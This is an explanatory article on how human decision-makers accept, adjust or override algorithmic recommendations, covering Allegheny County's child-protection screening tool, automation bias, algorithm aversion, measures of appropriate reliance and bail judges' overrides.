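# How users correct and override algorithmic recommendations in decision support

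## What can a decision-maker do with an algorithm's recommendation?

Algorithmic decision support gives a computed score, forecast or proposed decision to a person who makes the final choice. Judges consult risk scores before ruling on bail, clinicians read a program's suggested diagnosis, recruiters work down a ranked list of applicants, and planners start from a statistical sales forecast. The algorithm's output is the recommendation, and the person who receives it is the decision-maker. Rejecting or replacing the recommendation is an override, while changing it in part, such as raising a forecast by 10%, is an adjustment.

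The freedom to override an algorithm protects people from its mistakes only when decision-makers use it on faulty recommendations. Institutions that adopt these systems often present this freedom as a safeguard, but a decision-maker who overrides sound recommendations and accepts faulty ones makes the results worse, despite having full power to correct the algorithm.

### One call to a child-protection hotline

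Since August 2016, call screeners on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Call screeners are the caseworkers who take reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For less severe reports, state law lets the county choose between opening an investigation ("screening in") and dismissing the report ("screening out"). According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool uses administrative records to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Removal is a court's response to harm, so the likelihood of removal can differ from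 the likelihood of harm, which gives a screener who knows this one reason to depart from a score occasionally.

The call worker can first intervene before she runs the tool, when she checks the caller's account against official data, adds other relevant people in the household, and records who the alleged victims and perpetrators are. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which scored every child on a referral and displayed the highest score, so leaving out a sibling could change the result. The call worker cannot correct other input errors. For a time after the launch, a technical fault made database queries return zeros for facts that were on file, which made some of the displayed scores wrong.

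Researchers distinguish process control, the power to shape how an algorithm works, from outcome control, the power to change or reject its output. A screener who corrects the facts of one referral has a little process control, but she cannot choose which of several hundred data features the model uses or how much weight each one gets. The screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in 2022 did not know which features the model used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to learn how it worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the same habit as a collaborative "game" among staff who had received minimal information about the tool.

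After seeing the score, a hotline screener can compare it with private information, meaning relevant facts available to her but not to the algorithm. This is mostly the content of the call. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners built a causal story from the details of the allegation and used it to decide whether to rely on the score. In Colorado, where some counties use similar tools, Fitzpatrick and colleagues observed that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources.

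Screeners cannot adjust the tool's score, for example by changing a 17 to a 14, and their decision has only two possible values. The closest they came to adjusting the score was making their own rating. In an early study of the tool, screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of the threat to the child, then multiplied the two ratings. Their decisions were more closely related to this product than to the tool's score. People can adjust recommendations in numerical work such as sales forecasting, where experiments have tested whether being allowed to adjust a forecast makes people more willing to use it at all.

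In Allegheny, rejecting the recommendation is nearly the same step as escalating it. When the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener now sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software pre-selects an investigation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it pre-selects dismissal. Intake supervisors may override either default. The first version similarly required a supervisor's approval to screen out cases with the highest scores. Screeners can therefore follow the tool without effort but have to talk to a superior to disagree with it. Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of opposing it.

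Call screeners in Allegheny County and their supervisors often disagreed with the screening tool's automatic screen-ins. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported 61% agreement with them between December 2016 and November 2018. Another study of the tool's early use found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of them. The two figures do not match, perhaps because they cover different periods or count different people's decisions.

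Finally, a screener can report that the tool itself is wrong, which might correct all later cases, while an override corrects only one. In a process evaluation that Allegheny County (2019) published, 72% of screeners said that scores seemed inaccurate occasionally, and another 11% said a moderate amount of the time. Yet screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that their feedback counted for little. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services maintains that input from frontline staff has helped to shape the policies around the score. These accounts can both be true, because changing the policy on when a score triggers a default does not change the model.

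After the screening decision, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This keeps it from influencing their findings, but it also means that only hotline staff can catch a bad score.

These options are open to the decision-maker, whereas an appeal comes from the person affected, in this case a parent or a child. A parent who disputes an investigation does so from outside the agency, after the decision, and usually with far less information than the screener had. Contestability is the degree to which such a person can challenge a decision and get it changed. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 public submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics and found no agreement on what contestability is, beyond the idea that it protects individuals. They also recount findings that American states using algorithms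 had failed to tell people that a decision had been made, or how to appeal against it.

A screener's freedom to override the recommendation does not help a parent in that position. Sometimes the user and the person being assessed are the same, as in a system for evaluating psychotherapists that Lyons and colleagues discuss, where therapists use the software that assesses them. On a hotline they are different people, and the law also treats the two roles separately.

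### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when a screener opens an investigation because of a high score, despite everything she heard on the call. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the screener lets a worrying call go because no warning appeared. Some recent writers use the term more broadly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as over-reliance on automated recommendations in general. The narrower definition has the advantage of referring to something observable, the check that the person failed to make.

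The founding experiments came from aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best known in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported its main results, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same study in full.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map for waypoints and a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Each waypoint or red-zone reading was an event that required them to press a particular button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed which response to make. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events,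 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups faced the same events, so the difference shows the effect of having an aid. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%, with accurate instruments in front of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and Skitka counted only one student who followed none. These directives allow no control group, because people without an aid don't receive any. The 65% is therefore a base rate, and it is unclear how often students would have pressed the wrong button for other reasons.

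Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because most of its announcements were right. They did worse than the others only on the few events where it failed.

Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, also reports complacency in experts as well as novices, and finds that simple practice does not remove it.

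One explanation for this, stressed in the 2010 review, is limited attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as the joystick competed with the gauges. Skitka's first explanation is that checking takes effort, which seems pointless when the aid is usually right. She also suggests that people try less hard when they share a job, whether with a machine or with colleagues, and that some treat the computer as an authority.

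The questionnaire data fit the idea of shared responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). They answered after the flights, though, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. On average, the students underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who suspected more wrong directives tended to make fewer errors, according to the correlations in Skitka's table, although she describes the opposite relationship in her discussion of the table.

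A second person may not restore any vigilance that people lose when they share a task with a machine. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, 48 pairs made as many errors of both kinds as 48 people working alone. This casts doubt on a supervisor's signature as a second check, although a student co-pilot busy with multiplication problems is a weak stand-in for an experienced supervisor.

Anchoring is another explanation, and it fits judgements where no instrument shows the answer. A clinician who reads a suggested diagnosis before forming her own view starts from the suggestion and adjusts too little. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of a related effect, in which a good first impression of a system leads people to over-rely on it later.

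Which of these explanations applies depends on what the person knew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they are aware of that evidence and follow the system anyway. Limited attention and the wish to save effort explain the weak form well, but explaining the strong form requires something like deference to authority or real doubt about one's own reading of the evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a reminder to check the evidence can only help people who haven't already checked it.

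### Algorithm aversion

The opposite failing was named more recently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave that name to people's preference for human forecasts over those of a superior algorithm. The term applies only when the algorithm outperforms the available human judgement, because otherwise reluctance to use it may be good sense.

In their five studies, participants predicted either how well business-school students had done on their course or how American states ranked by airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were usually the participant's own, but in one study they came from an earlier participant. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error on the student task and 90 to 97% more on the airline task. Before choosing, some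 participants saw the model's results, some a human's, some both and some neither.

Seeing the model make forecasts made people less likely to bet on it. This held even for people who had just seen it beat the human, though in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the effect in this subgroup was not statistically significant. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but they did not consistently lose confidence in human forecasters after seeing larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

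Automation bias and algorithm aversion have been studied in largely separate bodies of research. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers on automation bias have mostly looked at diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Work on aversion has concentrated on predictions of the future, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong and people will see the algorithm's errors. A hotline screener predicts the future but also has evidence she can check, so she is prone to both failings. She may accept a score without examining it when she is tired, or reject a sound one after a run of false alarms.

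### Measuring appropriate reliance

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether users follow recommendations too readily or override them too often. Allegheny's 61% may look like a healthy balance, but it would be the same if staff had overridden the tool in exactly the wrong cases. It also includes referrals that staff would have investigated without a score, so the tool made no difference to those decisions.

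Appropriate reliance means following a recommendation when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. It excludes experiments that measured only agreement with a system or switching towards its advice.

The two standard measures come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. The person answers a case alone, sees the recommendation, and answers again. The measures count only cases where the first answer and the recommendation disagree because, as von Felten and colleagues note, agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the system.

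Relative AI reliance = switches to the right recommendation ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and a right recommendation

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and a wrong recommendation

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is the ideal for both. Take 100 yes-or-no cases:

| First answer | Recommendation | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
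|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Keeps the answer | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Holds firm in 6, gives way in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | Switches in 15, holds on in 7 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 22, or 0.68, and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. Final accuracy is 79%, compared with 70% for the person alone and 80% for the algorithm alone. Someone who chose the right answer whenever either the person or the algorithm had it would have reached 92%, because both were wrong in the other eight cases.

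So the advice raises the person's accuracy by nine points, but it is still one point below the algorithm's. Final accuracy equals the algorithm's accuracy plus the correct overrides minus the mistaken ones, here 80 + 6 − 7 = 79. Oversight improves on the algorithm's accuracy only when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

The same table shows that the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well someone uses recommendations. The person's final answer matches the recommendation in 87 cases out of 100. A second person could also accept 87, make 12 of her 13 overrides where the algorithm was wrong, and get 91% of the cases right. A third could make all 13 overrides where the algorithm was right and get 67% right. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists beside the two reliance measures, is the share of disagreements that end with the person adopting the system's answer,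 21 out of 34 in the example. It is only slightly more informative, because it counts the 15 good switches and the 6 bad ones alike.

Neither reliance measure is enough on its own. A person who always defers to the algorithm scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never defers scores the reverse. Experiments show a milder form of this trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1 to 25% compared with no explanation. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the explanations with examples look like a success.

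*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also shows how a single combined figure can mislead. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help participants reject wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

Equal gains on the two measures are also not equally valuable. In the example, raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 would produce about two more correct decisions, while raising relative self-reliance by 0.1 would produce about one, because the algorithm has the better record. The order would reverse if the algorithm had the worse record. The formulas also give the same weight to overlooking an endangered child and investigating a family needlessly.

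These measures suit the laboratory better than the workplace. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The measures all require a record of the person's answer before they see the recommendation, which people at work seldom make. Asking them to make one may change the behaviour under study, since the most complete form of automation bias is accepting a recommendation without having formed any view.

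Judging an override requires knowing whether the screener or the algorithm was right. At a child welfare hotline, the county learns much more about the families it investigates than about those it does not. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are visible only for some decisions. Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle every case because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues observe, risk is only one of the things a screener has to weigh. If a family was investigated the month before, for example, the screener may be right to dismiss a new report whatever its score.

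## Do people accept a recommendation more readily if they can adjust it?

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its output to some extent. Several experiments have found this, but their results differ on whether the resulting decisions are better. An institution can increase uptake, the share of people who choose to use an algorithm, without increasing scrutiny, the checking they give each recommendation once they use it.

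### Uptake with and without control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a remedy for the aversion they had named earlier. They reasoned that people dislike committing to a forecaster whose mistakes they cannot prevent, so they might tolerate the mistakes if they could step in when a forecast looks wrong.

Participants forecast the percentile at which real American high-school seniors had scored on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, including race, family socio-economic status, favourite subject and the number of friends not going to college. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students used the same nine facts. The experimenters told everyone, truthfully, that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles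 on average.

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory each made forecasts for 20 students. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, and nothing if it exceeded 25. Before starting, most had to make a single choice for all 20 students: whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus. Those who chose their own never saw the model's forecasts.

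Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts. Another group saw every forecast without having to choose the model first, and could use each one as much or as little as they liked.

The second study varied the size of the permitted adjustment. It had 816 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and a top bonus of $0.50. Without adjustment, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when the limit was either 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when it was 2.

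An earlier working paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, includes an experiment with a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. When participants couldn't change the algorithm's forecasts, 47% chose to use them. That rose to 75% when they could move each forecast by up to five ranks, and to 77% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

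Other researchers have mostly found the same. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Among the 180 participants who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 73.9% of those who could shift the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each input. The charts did not significantly change the share who chose the model, which was 63.9% with them and 60.2% without. Participants saw only the model's general logic, once, before they chose, so the result does not show whether explaining individual recommendations helps.

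In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another online recruitment platform. In their full paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, they describe the findings as only partly confirming the earlier effect and note problems of reproducibility.

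Two experiments gave participants a different choice. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the test-score task and the same model with 292 participants, mostly students, in Switzerland. Participants chose between the model's estimates and another person's, so nobody had to give up their own judgement to use the algorithm. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) had participants run competing firms and set prices. On average, 53% adopted a pricing algorithm when it took over all their decisions for a game, and 82% did when they could override it.

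| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Uptake without control | Uptake with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Own forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
| Test scores, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Own forecasts | 47% | 68–71% |
| Airline passengers (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Own forecasts | 47% | 75–77% |
| Bicycle rentals (Bohlen and colleagues) | Own forecasts | 51% | 74% |
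| Test scores, Switzerland (Sele and Chugunova) | Another person's estimates | 66% | 73% |
| Pricing (Normann and colleagues) | Own prices | 53% | 82% |

### Why tight limits hardly reduced uptake

The model misses by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a user who can adjust its estimates by only 2 can remove at most about a ninth of a typical error. If people wanted control in order to fix the model's mistakes, they should have found the limit of 2 much less attractive than the limit of 10. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much.

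The limits seem to have affected how much people adjusted the forecasts, even though the average adjustment was below the maximum in every group. People with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.00 on average, so those with limits of 5 or 2 should have adjusted by close to the maximum if they wanted similar changes. Instead they moved the forecasts by 2.61 and 1.33. They may have taken the limit as a hint about how large a sensible correction would be.

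The timing of the choice probably mattered too. Participants committed to a choice before seeing any forecasts, when they could not yet know which ones they would want to change or by how much. At that point they had only a general assurance that they could intervene, and a limit of 2 percentiles may have seemed much like a limit of 10. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test limits below 2 or above 10, so uptake may still fall at a smaller limit or rise at a larger one.

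People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they can adjust them. In a supplementary study, the same researchers offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose to use the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose to use the person's from 21% to 41%. The similar increases suggest that people are reluctant to commit to anyone else's judgement and that a little control reduces this reluctance.

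### When does limited adjustment improve accuracy?

In both published test-score studies described so far, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could not, because they used the model more often. A third study shows that the gain did not come from improving the model's forecasts.

In this study, 818 online participants made two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change the forecasts freely. Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. They could use their own forecasts, the model's forecasts unchanged, or the model's forecasts with adjustments, which were limited to 10 percentiles for some participants and unlimited for others.

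Second-round errors averaged 24.50 percentiles for people who used their own forecasts, 20.25 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely, 18.20 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged and 17.90 for those who adjusted them within the limit. The last two averages do not differ significantly, so limited adjustment had no detectable effect on accuracy, while free adjustment made the forecasts worse.

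People chose these methods themselves, so more careful forecasters may have favoured some of them. But comparisons between randomly assigned groups suggest the same conclusion. Participants who were offered limited adjustment as an option made smaller second-round errors than those who were offered free adjustment. In the first round, when nobody had a choice, the unchanged model was significantly more accurate than free adjustment, but its advantage over limited adjustment could have been due to chance.

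Whether control improves a group's accuracy depends on two effects, the benefit of extra uptake and the cost of the adjustments:

Group error = share using the model × error of the adjusted forecasts + share relying on themselves × error of their own forecasts

A rough calculation can combine the uptake in the second study with the errors in the third, since both used the same task and online marketplace. With 47% using the unchanged model, the group's average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or 21.5 percentiles. Raising uptake to 71% lowers it to 20.0, provided that adjustments don't make the model's forecasts worse. The benefit disappears if adjustments add about 2.1 percentiles to the model's error. Free adjustment added almost exactly that much in the third study, while limited adjustment added nothing. A limit helps because a forecast that moves by at most 2 percentiles can become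 at most 2 percentiles worse.

In the airline task, participants who could freely change 10 of the model's forecasts used the model far more often than those who could change none, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who used the model changed the 10 forecasts by an average of 4.17 ranks, a large change given that the model's average error was 4.3 ranks. Those who chose not to use it were unusually poor forecasters.

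People who can adjust a model freely sometimes do at least as well as people whose adjustments are limited. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 128.3 bicycles for people who could not adjust the model, 109.5 for those with the limit of 50, and 100.0 for those who could change its predictions at will. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. About a quarter of the limited group chose not to use the model and predicted without seeing its output, whereas everyone in the free group saw every prediction. Showing people the recommendation may therefore account for much of the improvement, because they anchor on it. The same thing seems to have happened in the first test-score study, where nobody who could use the model freely had an average error above 28 percentiles.

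Bohlen and colleagues also found that 68 of their 280 participants outperformed the model, and that 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that users can sometimes identify and correct a model's shortcomings. But some people would outperform it by luck over only 20 predictions, and every group's average error was well above the roughly 80 that the experimenters had announced for the model.

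In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting participants adjust an estimate made the forecasts less accurate. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants had to accept the estimate and 18.0 when they could adjust it. The calculation above explains why this result differs from the American ones. The researchers had selected human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's, so participants lost no accuracy by turning the algorithm down. Greater uptake therefore could not improve the forecasts, and the adjustments made them worse.

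### Which recommendations did people change?

Participants in the Swiss experiment who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, even though each estimate was already filled in and could have been submitted with no effort. The average adjustment was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero. These participants rated their confidence in their own estimates at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among people who could not adjust anything.

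Participants did not adjust the worst estimates more often or by larger amounts than the others. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of estimates, which missed the student's true rank by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the other estimates by 11.3. The source of the estimate made no difference to how often they intervened, but they made smaller changes to the algorithm's estimates than to the nearly identical human ones. The researchers conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

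That verdict is somewhat harsh, because the monitors saw the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback on their accuracy. If a student's result was 26 percentiles away from the forecast, the student's profile was probably misleading and would have misled a person too. The experiment shows that being able to adjust a forecast does not by itself enable people to find large errors, but not that they would miss errors that the available evidence exposed, as Skitka's students did even though they had accurate gauges.

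The pricing experiment shows an even sharper difference between adopting an algorithm and following it. Pairs of firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm if its price was at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that undercut its rival at 3 earned 180, but only until the rival responded. The algorithm had learned to charge 4, to punish any departure from that price by charging 1, and to return to 4 after both firms had charged 1.

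Participants who adopted the pricing algorithm with the right to override it often did override it. Depending on the game, they accepted a recommended price of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, and they replaced a recommended 1 with a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time. Replacing the 1 prolonged price wars, because the algorithm recommended 1 until both firms had charged it in the same round. Each firm earned about 69 per round when both had adopted the algorithm but could override it, compared with 120 when both had handed over their pricing completely.

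Normann and colleagues call this pattern "advice-specific algorithm aversion", in which people accept an algorithm in principle but reject its suggestions when following them looks costly. Rivalry may explain part of it, since a firm, unlike a forecaster, can gain on a competitor by undercutting it. The overrides also hurt only the firms. In the last game, the average market price was about 2.2 when firms had a recommending algorithm and 3.1 when no algorithm was available. The public might prefer people to override an algorithm built to keep prices high.

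### Acceptance without scrutiny

These results are encouraging for organisations whose staff refuse to use a good algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers against presenting the choice as all or nothing. They accept that people's adjustments will often make the forecasts slightly worse, because people who ignore the algorithm do much worse on their own. Participants were also more satisfied when they could adjust the forecasts, and those limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

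These results are less reassuring if the algorithm is biased, because a limit on adjustments restricts helpful corrections as much as harmful ones. If a model underrated one group of students by 10 percentiles, a user who noticed could add back only 2 percentiles under the tightest limit in the second study. People found that limit nearly as acceptable as one five times as large. An institution could therefore win its staff's acceptance by allowing small adjustments, while leaving the faulty recommendations almost unchanged.

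Being able to adjust a model may also make people more willing to use it unchanged later. In the third study, 30% of participants who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use it unchanged in the first. Using this model unchanged was a good decision, but with a biased model it would have meant giving up the ability to correct it. The comparison is imperfect because participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts in the first round, so they never learned how large their own errors were.

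People who have the final say can still be misled by incorrect recommendations. In two experiments by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect help affected their judgements. The experiments varied when the help arrived, not how much control participants had, so they do not show that control itself makes people less careful.

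None of the experiments that varied control directly tested the worry about bias. To test it, researchers would have to give people a biased algorithm, vary how much they can adjust it, and record how many people adopt it and how many of its biased outputs they correct. The test-score model used race as an input, but the main results are average errors over all students, so they would not show whether the model was less accurate for one racial group.

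In most of these studies, the algorithm was also more accurate than the participants, who had no information that it lacked. Leaving its forecasts alone was therefore close to the best strategy, and the data can't be used to tell people who checked each forecast and agreed with it from people who never checked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, and that tight limits may not help in such cases. None of their participants were professional forecasters.

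Higher uptake also depends on people being free to refuse the algorithm. Allegheny County requires its call screeners to see the score or the protocol message, though they can give it little weight. The right to override therefore adds less uptake there than it did in the laboratory.

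## Are overrides more accurate than the recommendations they replace?

Most participants in the experiments on control had no information beyond what the model used, so their changes had little chance of improving its forecasts. Judges, caseworkers and stock planners often have information the model lacks, which is a major reason for letting them override recommendations. Yet in the most careful study of real overrides, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm.

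### How often an override has to be right

The earlier calculation with 100 yes-or-no cases has a general form. Suppose the algorithm is right in a share A of cases, the decision-maker overrides a share r of its recommendations, and a share q of those overrides fall on wrong recommendations. She corrects rq of the cases and spoils r(1 − q), so:

Final accuracy = A + rq − r(1 − q) = A + r(2q − 1)

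When a decision has two options, overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them replace wrong recommendations and lower it if fewer than half do. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a decision-maker overrides 10% of its recommendations. If 40% of her overrides replace wrong recommendations, she corrects errors in 4% of all cases and introduces them in 6%, so accuracy falls to 78%. If 70% do, she corrects errors in 7% of cases and introduces them in 3%, so accuracy rises to 84%.

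If 40% of a person's overrides replace wrong recommendations (q = 40%), that is twice the rate expected by chance. Only 20% of the recommendations are wrong, so someone who overrode cases at random would replace a wrong one 20% of the time, and final accuracy would drop to 0.74. A person can therefore be better than chance at telling good recommendations from bad and still make the results worse. Improving on the algorithm gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, half of a person's overrides must replace wrong recommendations, ten times the chance rate, just to keep accuracy from falling.

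Very frequent overriding cannot improve accuracy, however skilled the person is. The algorithm in the example is wrong in 20% of cases, so at most 20% of its recommendations can be correctly overridden. Someone who overrides more than 40% will replace more correct recommendations than wrong ones, which lowers accuracy even if they catch every error.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. On a child-protection hotline, suppose that missing an endangered child is four times as harmful as investigating a family needlessly. An override then does more good than harm, on average, if:

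q > cost of the error a mistaken override causes ÷ sum of the costs of both errors

Suppose missing an endangered child is as harmful as four needless investigations. A screener who dismisses reports that the tool flagged must then be right 80% of the time to break even, while one who investigates reports that the tool would dismiss must be right only 20% of the time. If 40% of each kind of override are right, both kinds lower accuracy by the same amount, but their consequences differ. For every 100 overrides, the dismissals spare 40 families a needless investigation but miss 60 endangered children, a net loss equal to 200 needless investigations. The extra investigations reach 40 endangered children and disturb 60 families needlessly, a net gain equal to avoiding 100 needless investigations.

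A decision-maker may have good reason to override a recommendation without disputing the algorithm's estimate of risk, because she may weigh false positives and false negatives differently from the people who set the cutoff. Any fair test of overrides has to separate this kind of disagreement from a mistaken prediction.

### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

Calculating q requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. If a bail judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the court soon learns whether he comes back. But the court can't learn whether a defendant would have come back if the judge detains him against the algorithm's recommendation. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects every override that leads to detention.

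The records of released defendants don't reliably show how similar detained defendants would have behaved. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants with low risk scores. Judges release 80 of them, and 12 of those, or 15%, miss a hearing or get arrested again. Releasing all 100 would also produce a misconduct rate of 15% only if the other 20 would have misbehaved at the same rate, and the judges may have had good reasons to detain them. If half of those 20 would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate would be 22%. Without any assumption about them, it could be anything from 12% to 32%.

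In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant in their data. The resulting limits were so wide that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Their solution relies on the fact that the city they studied assigned defendants to judges effectively at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, but some judges released more of them than others. Suppose a judge who releases 80% of low-score defendants has a misconduct rate of 15% among those released, while a more lenient judge who releases 90% has a rate of 17%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 19% if every low-score defendant went free, as the algorithm recommends. Repeating this for many score cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct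 rate at each overall release rate.

Angelova and colleagues then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants but wants to release more of them, comparing the judge with an algorithm whose cutoff is loosened to release the same number gives a difference of zero, because both release exactly the same people. The comparison also avoids having to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. When the judge and the algorithm release the same number of defendants, every additional risky person the judge releases takes the place of a harmless person who stays in jail, so both kinds of error rise or fall together.

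The method depends on extending the line correctly beyond the judges' actual decisions. The researchers found similar results with straight and curved extensions. The results were also similar when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study of judges in a mid-Atlantic US city. The city gave judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

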